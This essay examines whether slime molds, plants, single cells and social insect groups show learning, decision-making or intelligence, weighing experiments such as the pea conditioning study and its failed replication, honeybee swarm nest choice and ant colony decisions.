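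Suppose two parallel tubes of length 1 and 2 compete to carry flow between the same food sources, and let growth be proportional to flow, so that *f*(*Q*) = *Q*. Computer versions of the model usually advance in steps of one time unit, according to *When does the Physarum Solver Distinguish the Shortest Path from other Paths* (2021). In one such step, a tube's conductivity *D* changes by *Q* − *D*, so its new conductivity equals the flow *Q* it carried. Let the total flow be 1 and let both tubes start with a conductivity of 1/2. The pressure difference is the same across both, so the flow divides in proportion to *D*/*L*, where *L* is the tube's length, and the short tube gets two-thirds of it.

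| Step | Conductivity of short tube | Conductivity of long tube | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 8 |

The ratio of the short tube's conductivity to the long tube's doubles at every step because the long tube is twice as long. After ten steps the ratio is 1,024, and the long tube has practically gone. Even if the long tube began with a hundred times the conductivity of the short one, the short tube would overtake it at the seventh step. If the long tube were only 5 per cent longer, the ratio would take about fourteen steps to double.

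This calculation depends only on the ratio of the lengths, which fits an experiment described in Reid's review. Slime molds that could connect two food sources by a short or a long route around a circular arena consistently preferred the short one, even when the researchers changed the arena's size.

Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma proved in *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* (2011) that the proportional version of the model always ends at the shortest path, whatever the network and however the slime mold is initially distributed in it. The proof depends on growth being proportional to flow. If growth followed the square of the flow instead, the long tube in the two-tube example would win when it started with more than four times the short tube's conductivity. If growth followed the square root, both tubes would survive, and the short one would end up with twice the long one's conductivity.

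Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki thought an S-shaped growth curve, which levels off at high flow, was more realistic than proportional growth because real tubes have a maximum width. With that curve, the outcome can depend on the starting state, and sometimes both routes survive. The mathematical guarantee therefore applies to the version of the model they considered less realistic. They also acknowledged that the evidence for the feedback was only qualitative, and that nobody knew how the gel and fluid produced it.

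Modellers still disagree about the details. *A revised model of fluid transport optimization in Physarum polycephalum* (2016) proposes that a tube responds to the pressure gradient along it rather than the amount of flow. Gyllingberg, Tian and Sumpter (2025), in *A minimal model of cognition based on oscillatory and current-based reinforcement processes*, object that earlier models don't explicitly describe how the amount of material at each junction rises and falls as the organism pulses. In their own model, each food site alternately takes in and releases material, and the network settles into efficient routes provided the sites pulse sufficiently out of step.

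The gel in a slime mold breaks down into fluid only when the pressure is high enough, so its response comes in steps. Proverbio and Giordano (2025), in *Threshold sensing yields optimal path formation in Physarum polycephalum*, represent this in a still more recent model as an electrical circuit, and prove that such thresholds produce a unique optimal path. But they assume that the slime mold has already explored the maze, and their circuit's parameters do not correspond exactly to anything a biologist can measure. They also say it is still unclear whether the living cell really solves its tasks optimally.

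### Soap films and electric currents

Some lifeless things also settle into short paths. If somebody dips two glass plates joined by pins into soapy water, surface tension shrinks the film left between them into a short network connecting the pins. The film can get stuck in a network that is shorter than similar ones but not the shortest possible. Electric current divides among parallel wires in the way that loses the least energy as heat. The tube model's equations for flow are the same as those for electric circuits, with pressure in place of voltage.

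Current, however, never abandons the longer of two ordinary wires. If the wires are identical except that one is twice as long, the current divides two to one and stays that way, because the wires don't change much when current passes through them. The short route takes over completely only if use makes a route easier to use. This can happen with electronic components called memristors, whose resistance depends on their history, and Proverbio and Giordano cite simulated memristor circuits that solve mazes. Chemical reactions may solve mazes by a different mechanism. In *Morphogenesis of tube network in true slime mold*, Nakagaki and Yamada suggested that chemical waves spreading through a maze could navigate it.

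Drawing on the same physics, Baluška and Levin's *On Having No Head* describes the slime mold as a living medium that carries out a minimisation principle, and treats it as a base case for understanding goal-directed activity in more complicated bodies. A sceptic could reply that if minimisation is enough, the soap film is a simpler base case.

Having a physical mechanism doesn't by itself show that the slime mold lacks intelligence, since brains have physical mechanisms too. But the tube model shows that the cell could find the shortest path without representing the maze or the path's length, so the maze result isn't good evidence of such a representation. If intelligence is defined only as achieving goals, the mechanism doesn't matter and the slime mold's success still counts, but then there is a case for counting a maze-solving circuit's success too.

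Bennett's unity condition supports a similar conclusion. It allows talk of desires only when such talk brings together episodes that have nothing else in common. If one rule about flow and growth explains all the pruning, the slime mold's behavior in the maze is no reason to say that it wants a short path.

Unlike a soap film, a slime mold's network depends on the organism's condition. When researchers give the same amount of slime mold less food, it keeps more connecting tubes. Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki explain this as a trade-off between covering the food and keeping the cell connected. Reid also describes a tube between two food sources that had to cross a brightly lit region. The tube bent so that more of its length lay in the dark and less in the light. A ray of light bends in a similar way when it enters glass, so even this behavior has a nonliving parallel, although the ray, unlike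 the slime mold, can't be harmed by taking another path.

### Trails, timing and habituation

The tube model starts with a network that already covers the ground, so it explains little about how a slime mold finds its way through unexplored territory. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) studied this with a test from robotics. *Physarum* leaves a trail of translucent slime as it crawls. The researchers offered 40 slime molds a choice between a clean arm and a slime-coated arm of a Y-shaped maze, with the same food at both ends, and 39 took the clean one. When both arms were coated, the slime molds crossed the slime and showed no preference.

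The researchers then placed a U-shaped barrier between a slime mold and a well of sugar solution. Sugar spread through the agar under the barrier and drew the cell into the trap, which it could escape only by moving away from the highest concentration of sugar. Within 120 hours, 23 of 24 slime molds reached the well on clean agar, but only 8 of 24 did on agar that other slime molds had already coated, which hid the cell's own trail. Those on coated agar also spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already covered.

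When Reid and colleagues removed the barrier, slime molds reached the sugar about equally fast on both surfaces, and only one in each group failed. This suggests that the coating had not simply slowed the cells or masked the sugar. The experiment is better evidence than most because removing the supposed memory produced the loss that the hypothesis predicted. The memory is modest, consisting of a mark on the ground and a tendency to avoid it. The slime mold has no record inside its body of where the barrier is.

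The network can also record where food was. According to Reid, tubes near a food source thicken because the food releases a softening agent inside the cell, which travels with the flow, while tubes that lead elsewhere shrink. The resulting pattern of widths affects how the cell responds when it meets more food in the same direction. This is similar to the tube model, in which each tube's conductivity depends on earlier flows.

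Timing is much harder to explain with that model. In another experiment from Reid's review, researchers exposed slime molds to short spells of cold, dry air at regular intervals, for example once an hour, and the cells slowed down each time. After three spells, they also slowed when a fourth was due, although the air had not changed. When no more spells came, they resumed a steady pace, but a single new spell, even six hours later, brought back the anticipatory slowing. The cell may keep time with its own pulsing, as rats seem to use an internal oscillator, but Reid notes that nobody has tested this in *Physarum*.

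Habituation bears directly on Colvin's definition, which requires an individual to learn. Researchers made slime molds cross a bridge containing quinine, a bitter repellent, to reach food. Over five days, the cells gradually became less reluctant to cross. Cells used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and cells used to caffeine still avoided quinine, so tiredness or a general loss of sensitivity to repellents can't explain the change. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning as a change in a system's internal state after a stimulus, followed by an appropriate change in how it responds to that stimulus. Habituation meets that definition, though it is among the simplest forms of learning, and whether it amounts to cognition is disputed.

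Habituation may also have a very simple mechanism. In experiments with table salt, habituated slime molds had absorbed large amounts of it and carried it in their fluid. This would explain why a habituated cell passes on its tolerance when it fuses with one that has never been exposed to the repellent. The experimenters described the second cell as acquiring a learned behaviour, but Reid objects that after fusion there is only one cell, with mixed contents.

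These results fit Bennett's condition better than the maze does. Cold air, quinine, light and old slime have no physical stimulus in common, and the cell seems to handle them by different means, yet most of the responses help it feed or avoid danger. Natural selection could have kept the whole set of responses for that reason. The case is incomplete because Bennett also wanted an observer to be able to predict new ways of getting food, and most of these experiments show one established response at a time.

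### Where slime molds fail

The best evidence of flexibility comes from a maze based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with more than 32,000 possible routes. Reid reports that slime molds at first occasionally built a shortest path through it but often built longer networks. When the researchers then changed the maze, many withdrew completely and flowed through it again, and this time they always found a shortest path. No thermostat has this kind of plasticity. The first attempts also count against any simple claim that *Physarum* finds the shortest path, which one would expect from the proportional tube model.

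The slime trail can also be a handicap. Trails helped in open spaces and simpler mazes, but in mazes with several long dead ends, a cell that took a wrong turn was slow to come back because it had to cross its own slime to get out.

*Physarum* also makes a kind of irrational choice that humans and other animals make. Researchers offered slime molds two food sources, one richer and the other safer because it lay in dimmer light, balanced so that the slime molds had no preference. Adding a third, worse option changed the choice between the original two, although it should have made no difference. This shows that slime molds somehow compare their options, though not necessarily well.

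In one experiment, slime molds habituated to salt after a single prolonged exposure, but in a later study, those repeatedly exposed to salt avoided it more. The later study suggests that this happened because more salt had built up in their cells than in the earlier experiment.

Reid found only one published claim that *Physarum* can learn an association between two stimuli, as Pavlov's dogs did with a signal and food. In that study, slime molds that had been exposed to food and cold together later moved towards the cold, while untrained ones avoided it. The cells may simply have got used to the cold, which also alters their metabolism and speed. The experimenters conceded that there were simpler explanations than association.

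## Do plants, bacteria and single cells learn and decide?

Slime molds get used to quinine, but nobody has shown convincingly that they can learn to link one stimulus with another. Biologists have looked for both kinds of learning in plants and in other single cells, and for something like decisions in bacteria. Much of this work belongs to basal cognition, the research programme on sensing, memory, learning and decision in organisms and cells without neurons and in very simple animals. Its main claim is that cognition is older than neurons, and that brains extended abilities single cells already had.

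*On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025) describes two ways of asking where cognition begins. Many philosophers start with a definition, for example that cognition requires mental representations, and then ask which organisms meet it. Researchers in basal cognition start with a list of abilities, including perception, memory, learning, anticipation, decision-making and valence (treating some things as good and others as bad). They then look for these abilities, and the mechanisms behind them, in distantly related organisms. The list draws on abilities that researchers had already reported in bacteria, so bacteria can be expected to do well on it.

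### Varying within a lifetime

Trewavas defines plant intelligence as adaptively variable growth and development during an individual's lifetime. The definition specifies growth because a plant can't travel to water. The lifetime limit excludes evolution, as Wang's commentary also does. A cactus's spines are useful but don't qualify, because they evolved over many generations. Extra root growth in dry soil does qualify, because the same seedling would have grown less root in wet soil.

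The clause does not require learning, however. *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (Markel, 2020) distinguishes instincts, which evolution has shaped, from learned behaviour, which an individual develops by interacting with its environment. A plant that followed the same inherited rule in every dry spell would still vary its root growth adaptively. Trewavas's definition therefore covers both instinct and learning, while Colvin's covers only learning. Trewavas's definition excludes thermostats only because it specifies "growth and development", since a thermostat's output also varies usefully during its lifetime.

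### Chemotaxis and decisions

Many bacteria move towards food and away from poisons, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis. *Escherichia coli*, for example, swims straight for a moment, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. In The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*, the biologist Ken Cheng explains that to do this, a microbe must sense a particular chemical, compare its present concentration with the one moments before, and then carry on or try another path.

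Suppose a bacterium doesn't steer, and half its runs go towards food and half go away from it. Each run lasts two seconds if the food concentration is rising and one second if it is falling. After 100 runs, the bacterium has swum towards the food for 100 seconds and away from it for 50, so it is closer by the distance it swims in 50 seconds.

Chemotaxis is feedback control with a short memory. A thermostat compares the temperature with a fixed setting, but the bacterium compares what it senses now with what it sensed just before, so it needs some trace of the earlier reading. New readings soon replace that trace, and the rule for using it stays the same, so chemotaxis is not learning in Markel's sense.

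Markel does count it as a decision, because the response depends on the strength of a cue or on several cues together. *Plant cognition after Darwin* (Pecere, 2026) quotes an 1880 passage in which Charles Darwin and his son Francis describe something similar in roots. They report that a root bends away from an object that presses on one side of its tip. When two stimuli act on the tip at once, one prevails, which the Darwins thought reflected its importance for the plant's life. They wrote that the tip acts "like the brain of one of the lower animals", but they also stressed that plants have no nerves, and Pecere argues that they did not mean to credit plants with intentions.

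Deciding in this sense means only that competing influences produce one of several possible responses. Kitchen scales with a weight in each pan also do this when they tip one way. Unlike the scales' response, those of the bacterium and the root tend to help them survive, but calling these responses decisions will not persuade anyone who doubts that adaptation amounts to intelligence.

### Habituation in Mimosa

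Habituation is the gradual weakening of a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus. The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaflets when disturbed, probably as a defence against herbivores. A folded leaf catches less light, so the plant would lose a lot of light if it folded at every raindrop. *Habituation as optimal filtering* points out that Mimosa reopens its leaves during rain even though the drops keep hitting them.

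In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (2014), Gagliano, Renton and colleagues dropped potted Mimosa plants 15 centimetres onto foam. They trained 56 plants, half in dim light and half in brighter light, with seven series of 60 drops in a single day. Leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops, and by the end of training they had stopped closing at all. Plants in dim light habituated faster and more fully. The researchers had predicted this, because a plant short of light loses more by keeping its leaves shut.

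A plant's response may weaken because its leaves are too exhausted to fold or its sensors have become less sensitive, so a weaker response doesn't prove that the plant has learned. The review *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* describes the same problem in Hydra, a small pond animal. In 1905 a researcher found that Hydra stopped contracting after frequent jolts, but he did not check whether they were simply tired. About 50 years later, others showed that Hydra that had stopped responding to jolts still contracted in response to light.

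Gagliano and colleagues used the same kind of control. After the last series of drops, they shook each plant for five seconds, and the leaves folded, so the leaves could evidently still move and the plants could still detect a disturbance. Ten minutes later, they dropped the plants again, and by the end of that series the leaves were open.

The critic Biegler nevertheless suspected that the plants had stopped folding their leaves because of fatigue. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017), in *Plants learn and remember*, replied that an exhausted plant could not have folded its leaves when shaken. This rules out complete exhaustion, but a partly tired leaf might still fold after a strong jolt and not after a weak one. That explanation is less likely because shaking was about as effective as a single drop at making fresh plants fold. Researchers could test it further by training some plants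 with shaking and then dropping them. If plants stopped folding in response to whichever stimulus they were trained with but still folded in response to the other, a difference in strength could not be the reason.

The evidence for lasting memory is weaker. Six days after training, plants kept in dim light still had open leaves at the end of a series of 60 drops. Other plants, which had trained in dim light and then spent 28 undisturbed days in brighter light, did as well as before, and fatigue could hardly last that long. But because the researchers measured the leaves only after all 60 drops, a plant that had forgotten everything could have habituated again within the first few. Gagliano and colleagues admit they cannot rule this out for the six-day test. They add that some plants did not fully close their leaves when dropped, and others reopened them after two or three drops. Measuring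 the leaves after the first drop would have given better evidence.

### Habituation in Stentor

*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that lives in ponds and grows to about a millimetre. It curls into a ball when something disturbs it, and it can't feed while curled up. In a 2023 experiment that The Transmitter describes, a device regularly jolted dishes of Stentor. At first the cells curled up at every jolt, but over time more of them stayed open.

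Stentor also relearns faster than it first learned. After a rest, the cells contract as often as they did at the start, but they stop contracting sooner in a second series of taps. Fatigue does not readily explain this, because cells that contract normally again seem to have recovered. Some trace of the first series must remain after the cell's behaviour returns to normal.

The mechanism matters to researchers in basal cognition because they hope to find processes that cells and brains share. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026), the university's account of a study by its own scientists, says that Stentor uses molecular machinery like that of neurons. The study's abstract, in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), also reports that two drugs that impair protein production made the cells habituate faster, contrary to the effect of such treatments in animals.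 Stentor and neurons may therefore share some parts but use them differently.

### Peas in a Y-shaped maze

Associative learning is more demanding than habituation. Pavlov's dogs salivated at food without training, so psychologists call the food an unconditioned stimulus. After a metronome had repeatedly sounded just before food arrived, the dogs salivated at the metronome alone. The metronome had become what psychologists call a conditioned stimulus.

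Mimosa is awkward for such experiments because a leaf takes about 15 minutes to recover, according to *Learning in Plants*, a review of work on the species, and an animal usually forms an association only if the two events come close together. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, used pea seedlings instead, with blue light in place of food and a breeze from a small fan in place of the metronome. Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. In three sessions a day for three days, the fan blew alone for an hour, then with the light on for half an hour, and then the light stayed on alone for another half hour. The fan and light were always in the same arm of the Y for some seedlings and always in opposite arms for others. The light changed arms between sessions, so only the fan's position predicted where the light would appear.

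On the fourth day, when the seedlings were about to reach the fork, 26 of them received the fan but no light. The researchers placed the fan so that, based on the training, it signalled light in the arm that had not been lit last. Of the seedlings trained with fan and light together, 62 per cent grew towards the fan, and of those trained with them apart, 69 per cent grew away from it. In total, 17 seedlings grew into the arm where the fan signalled light and 9 did not. Another 19 seedlings received neither fan nor light, and all of these grew into the arm that had last been lit.

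Sensitisation could produce a similar result without any association. A sensitised organism becomes more responsive in general after a strong or repeated stimulus, so bouts of light might make a plant react to wind as well. The usual control is a group that receives the same amount of wind and light, but at unrelated times. If only the plants that received them in a fixed sequence later respond to wind, the pairing must matter. Gagliano and colleagues had no such group. Their comparison of plants trained in different ways was a partial substitute, because a plant that had merely become attracted to wind would have grown towards the fan however it had been trained. They also suggested testing for sensitisation by presenting the light before the fan, but left this for later work.

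The experiment's design does not rule out that the fan simply disrupted growth towards the light. For every tested seedling, the arm where the fan predicted light was also the arm without the most recent light. Disrupted seedlings would grow at random, so about half would end up in the "correct" arm, and 17 or more out of 26 would do so about one time in twelve. The paper's striking statistics come from comparing the tested seedlings with the undisturbed ones, which all followed the light. This comparison is good evidence that the fan had an effect, but much weaker evidence that the plants had learned what it predicted.

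A second experiment, with 83 seedlings, adds some support. Most seedlings trained during their normal day again grew towards the fan, compared with 47 per cent and 20 per cent in two groups trained at other phases of their daily cycle. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that peas learn best when they would normally find light.

### The failed replication

Markel repeated the main experiment with 203 seedlings in the four main groups, compared with 73 in the matching groups of the original. The original experimenters scored the plants themselves, whereas Markel used an observer who had no other part in the experiment and did not know how each seedling had been treated. About 40 per cent of Markel's plants grew too fast or too slowly to be included.

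The fan made no significant difference, whether fan and light had been together in training (p = 0.34) or apart (p = 0.39). If the fan had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance 34% and 39% of the time. Markel also tested whether the fan disrupted seedlings trained with light alone, and found no significant sign that it did.

The undisturbed seedlings, however, had only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light, which makes the failure hard to interpret. If Pavlov's dogs had not salivated at food, their failure to salivate at the metronome would have been little evidence about whether dogs can learn. The slight tendency also weakens the test of whether a fan disrupts growth towards the light, since there was hardly any such growth to disrupt.

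In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) objected mainly that stray light may have confused Markel's seedlings, whose tubes stood close together in a small cabinet. Their own tubes had stood about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, accepted that the closer spacing raised the background light, but argued that each tube's own lamp supplied the great majority of the light its seedling received. Markel also found the original result surprising. Seedlings of thale cress, a small plant that biologists often study, have barely begun to bend after an hour of light, yet every undisturbed pea in the first study had grown towards the side lit for a single hour, even though earlier sessions had lit the other side.

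Other differences could matter. Markel used a different variety of pea, because the original was unavailable, and raised the seedlings under red and blue LEDs instead of white fluorescent lamps. Cvrčková and Konrádová propose in *Associative learning in plants* that the quality of the light the seedlings received earlier may explain the failure.

Paco Calvo, a philosopher at the University of Murcia who is sympathetic to plant cognition, also tried to repeat the experiment with his group, MINT Lab. Their paper *A case study of learning in plants* reports 11 problems that any replication must solve, including problems with transplanting the seedlings and with the apparatus. The most serious is that the tubes are opaque, so nobody can see how a seedling moves before it enters an arm. MINT Lab concluded that the existing set-up can neither establish associative learning nor rule it out. The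 group planned a replication with time-lapse photography, seeds from the original researcher, and a method of analysis published in advance. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only Markel's attempt, which it records as a failure.

Newer studies of plant learning use different methods. In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) repeatedly gave Mimosa two days with light followed by one without. The plants came to move more in the dark early morning before days that were due to have light. The researchers varied the length of the days to separate counting from timing, and they argue that the plants respond to the number of light periods. In *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, researchers paired ultrasound with drought and found that one stimulus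 could later produce the gene activity associated with the other. They present this as confirming the pea study. But they measured gene activity, not growth or movement, so the result can't show whether peas learn to grow towards a predicted light.

### Association in single cells

The evidence that single cells can learn associations is also disputed. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* reviews Beatrice Gelber's old conditioning experiments on *Paramecium*, a swimming single-celled organism. Most scientists had dismissed such results as impossible to reproduce or open to simpler explanations, but the paper argues that the criticisms of Gelber should be re-examined.

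Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Where Association Ends*, a review of more than a century of work. They found no adequate evidence of associative learning in single-celled organisms or plants, although evidence was accumulating for many groups of invertebrates.

In the same year, an international team reported conditioning in three species of amoeba. According to The Transmitter, amoebas in an electric field naturally move towards the cathode. When the researchers put attractive food chemicals at the other electrode, the anode, the cells began to move there, and they still did so later when the chemicals were absent. Cheng thinks this is probably the best evidence from single cells, because the amoebas went against their natural tendency. A general rise in responsiveness would not obviously reverse a cell's direction. But exposure to food and current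 might change a cell's physiology in some other way, as cold may do in slime molds, so it is important to compare cells that received both together with cells that received them separately.

A 2026 preprint reports associative learning in Stentor too. The Harvard neuroscientist Samuel Gershman told Refractor that the result surprised him because nobody had found such learning in Stentor before and the evidence from other single cells was controversial. The study had not yet gone through peer review.

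### Cognition without intelligence

Supporters of basal cognition, among them Calvo, Matthew Sims, Pamela Lyon and Michael Levin, argue from evolution, and their case does not depend on the peas. Evolution usually modifies what already exists, so a nervous system probably makes use of older ways of storing and using information. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims compare the programme with the study of embryo development. In the 1960s the biologist Ernst Mayr thought it futile to look for corresponding genes in distantly related animals, but researchers later found that related genes help lay out the bodies of flies and many other animals.

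The comparison is a good reason to look for shared mechanisms, but it doesn't show that they exist. Two organisms may have inherited an ability from a common ancestor or evolved it separately, and Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims urge researchers to distinguish these possibilities. The unexpected effect of the drugs on Stentor shows why this distinction is necessary. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims also doubt that comparing mechanisms will by itself bring the revolution in cognitive science that some supporters expect.

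Critics raise different objections. Loy and colleagues ask for better evidence that what others call learning in cells and plants resembles the learning psychologists study. The philosopher Carrie Figdor observes that the same mathematical model can fit a bacterium and an animal without showing any relation between them. The equations for feedback control also fit a thermostat. Fred Adams, another philosopher, holds that cognition requires a particular kind of representation. On that view, no habituation experiment could show that a bacterium is cognitive.

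The plant biologist Lincoln Taiz has argued mainly against plant consciousness. In *Debunking a myth*, Taiz, Jon Mallatt and their colleagues reject the pea study as evidence for it and cite a review that found nobody had replicated any of the earlier positive results on association in plants. Even a successful replication would not establish consciousness because, as Markel notes, learning does not imply experience.

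Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, proposes a compromise that uses "cognition" broadly and "intelligence" narrowly. She attributes minimal cognition to an organism that combines several signals according to context, selects flexibly among responses, uses information beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjusts as a whole in ways that a simple stimulus–response rule can't describe. She thinks plants meet these criteria. An ordinary thermostat does not, because it uses only one signal. She reserves intelligence in the strong sense for conscious, representational or deliberative problem-solving, and finds no good evidence of that in plants.

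This would give people a word for what crows have and moss lacks, which they lose if they use "intelligence" as Trewavas does. It would not settle the matter for someone who defines intelligence as achieving goals. By that definition, a plant that finds light in many conditions has at least a little intelligence, whether or not it learned to.

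## Are ant colonies, bee swarms and human groups intelligent beyond their members?

An ant has a brain and can learn, so few people would deny that it has a little intelligence. The question about a colony is whether it has some intelligence that its ants lack. Ten ants that each carry a crumb home do ten times as much work as one ant, but that doesn't make the group more intelligent than one ant.

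A group is intelligent beyond its members if it solves problems that they cannot, by a process that is not one member's thinking. The second condition is needed because a quiz team with a professor in it may answer questions that nobody else on the team could, even though the professor alone is answering them.

### Finding a fair comparison

The test is hard to apply because groups and their members usually face different problems. Nobody can give the same puzzle to a brain and to one of its neurons, for example. Animals are easier to study because many do similar things alone and together. *The 2024 Motile Active Matter Roadmap* (2024) suggests giving groups of every size the same kind of puzzle at different levels of difficulty and recording the hardest one each size can solve. Speed alone is not enough because, as *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017) notes,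 a larger group of insects that follow the same rules may build faster without doing anything new.

A group also has more chances to be lucky. Suppose a monkey on its own opens a puzzle box 30 per cent of the time. If four monkeys try separately, at least one succeeds 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), so a group of four has to beat 76 per cent, not 30. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* describes an experiment with this control, comparing real groups of marmosets, a small monkey, with the pooled scores of marmosets tested alone. The real groups solved more problems, and solved them faster, because the animals persevered more, especially after a companion had solved a complex task. Company seems to have made individual monkeys try harder, so the result meets only half of the test.

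### How a honeybee swarm picks a nest site

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and the swarm of up to 10,000 bees hangs from a branch while a few hundred scouts search for a hollow tree. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino, American Scientist, 2006) explains how the scouts choose one. A first-rate home has more than 20 litres of space and a small entrance several metres above the ground.

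A scout that finds a promising cavity inspects it, flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the swarm. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, circles back to where she started and repeats the run. The angle of the run gives the direction of the site, and its duration gives the distance. Other scouts follow the dance and fly to the site, but they dance for it only if they also judge it good.

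The better the site, the longer a scout dances. A first-rate one may earn 100 circuits or more on her first return, and a mediocre one about a dozen. She keeps revisiting the site, and each time she comes back her dance is about 15 circuits shorter, until she stops. This fading exaggerates differences in quality. If one scout starts at 90 circuits and another at 30, their totals are

90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 and 30 + 15 = 45

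so a threefold difference at the start becomes a sevenfold difference in advertising. Recruits to the better site then dance for it too, which brings still more recruits, while the supporters of poorer sites drop out sooner.

A bee swarm starts preparing to fly to a new nest site once enough scouts, a quorum, are there together. Seeley and his colleagues had suspected that the scouts waited until all the dancers agreed. They tested this on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has almost no trees and therefore no natural nest sites. When offered two identical boxes, swarms routinely took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both. Preparations for flight began once about 15 bees were at one box at the same time. In another test, the researchers put five desirable boxes side by side to spread out the scouts at that spot. Swarms took off after 442 minutes on average, compared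 with 196 minutes when there was one box.

Scouts that find a quorum return to the swarm and make a high-pitched piping signal, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. The warm-up usually takes an hour or more, and the dancers nearly always agree by the end of it. When they don't, the swarm takes off, fails to fly away and has to settle again.

Researchers tested how well bee swarms choose by giving five swarms, one at a time, a choice between four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box. Scouts never found the large box first, but the swarm chose it in four of the five trials. If the swarms had picked boxes at random, the chance of doing that well would have been less than 1%.

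Seeley, Visscher and Passino also built a computer model in which they could change the bees' habits. With a smaller quorum, the simulated swarms decided quickly but often badly, and with a larger one they decided well but slowly. A quorum of 15 to 20 bees gave the best balance of speed and accuracy, close to the 10 to 20 that real swarms use. The swarm also depends on scouts losing enthusiasm even for an excellent site. When simulated dances faded too slowly, quorums formed at several sites at once and the decision failed.

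### Stop signals and brains

Scouts also interfere with each other. A bee sometimes butts a dancer with her head while giving a short buzz, and after enough of these stop signals the dancer gives up. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, offered swarms two identical boxes and marked visitors to one with pink paint and visitors to the other with yellow. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. After the decision, scouts gave stop signals to dancers of both colours without this bias, which helps to bring every scout home before the flight. During the decision, 66 per cent of dancers received stop signals when there were two boxes, compared with 26 per cent when there was only one.

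Models of how primate brains make choices contain something very similar. One group of neurons gathers evidence for each option, the evidence slowly leaks away, each group inhibits the others, and the first group to reach a threshold determines the choice. A simple version for two equally good options is

d*x*/d*t* = *I* − *kx* − *wy*

d*y*/d*t* = *I* − *ky* − *wx*

where *x* and *y* are the activity of the two groups, *I* is the incoming evidence, *k* is the rate of leakage and *w* is the strength of inhibition. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

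d(*x* − *y*)/d*t* = (*w* − *k*)(*x* − *y*)

If *w* is smaller than *k*, any lead one group gains shrinks and the two stay level. If *w* is larger, the lead grows until one option wins. When *w* exceeds *k* by 0.1 per minute, for example, the lead doubles about every seven minutes.

Seeley and colleagues derived more detailed equations from the behaviour of individual bees and found the same kind of threshold. A swarm choosing between two equally good sites would stay deadlocked if scouts rarely gave stop signals, or gave them to every dancer they met. If scouts gave enough stop signals to dancers for the rival site, the swarm would settle on one site at random. When the sites differed enough in quality, it would settle on the better one.

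Brains seem to make some of their choices in the same way, through simple units that push and inhibit each other, so it is harder to dismiss the swarm's choice because it comes from such units. But the similarity covers only choosing one option from a few, which is a small part of what brains do. Figdor's warning about bacteria also applies to bees, since two systems can fit the same equations without having much else in common.

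The swarm clearly meets the process part of the test, because no bee surveys all the sites and picks one. It is less certain that the swarm does something a single bee couldn't. The trials on Appledore Island did not test a lone scout on the same five boxes, and she might have done quite well.

### Ant colonies that avoid single ants' mistakes

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* can be used to compare a colony directly with a single ant. A whole colony can live inside a hollow acorn and moves house readily, so researchers can offer both the same nests. The biologists Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt did several experiments of this kind.

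One experiment used decoys. Ants prefer dark nests with narrow entrances, so an ant may find a dark nest with a wide entrance about as attractive as a brighter nest with a narrow one. A third nest, as dark as the first but with an even wider entrance, is worse than the first and should make no difference. But it can make the first nest look better and change the ant's choice. Slime molds make the same kind of mistake. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises the earlier work and reports that decoys mislead single ants but not colonies. Having too many options also makes single ants, but not colonies, choose badly. In Sasaki and Pratt's experiment, single ants could manage two nests but were overloaded by eight.

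The probable reason is that most ants in a large colony visit only one of the nests, so the decoy cannot distort their view of the other two. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant either accepts a nest and recruits others to it or rejects it and keeps looking. The model reproduces the choices that colonies make, although no ant in it compares two nests.

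Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, show how yes-or-no answers can add up to a comparison. If ten ants have standards from 1 to 10 on a scale of quality, and each accepts any nest that meets her standard, a nest of quality 7 gets seven acceptances and a nest of quality 5 gets five. The colony has ranked the nests, though each ant judged only whether a nest was good enough for her. This relies on the ants having different standards. If all ten had a standard of 4, both nests would get ten acceptances and the colony could not tell them apart.

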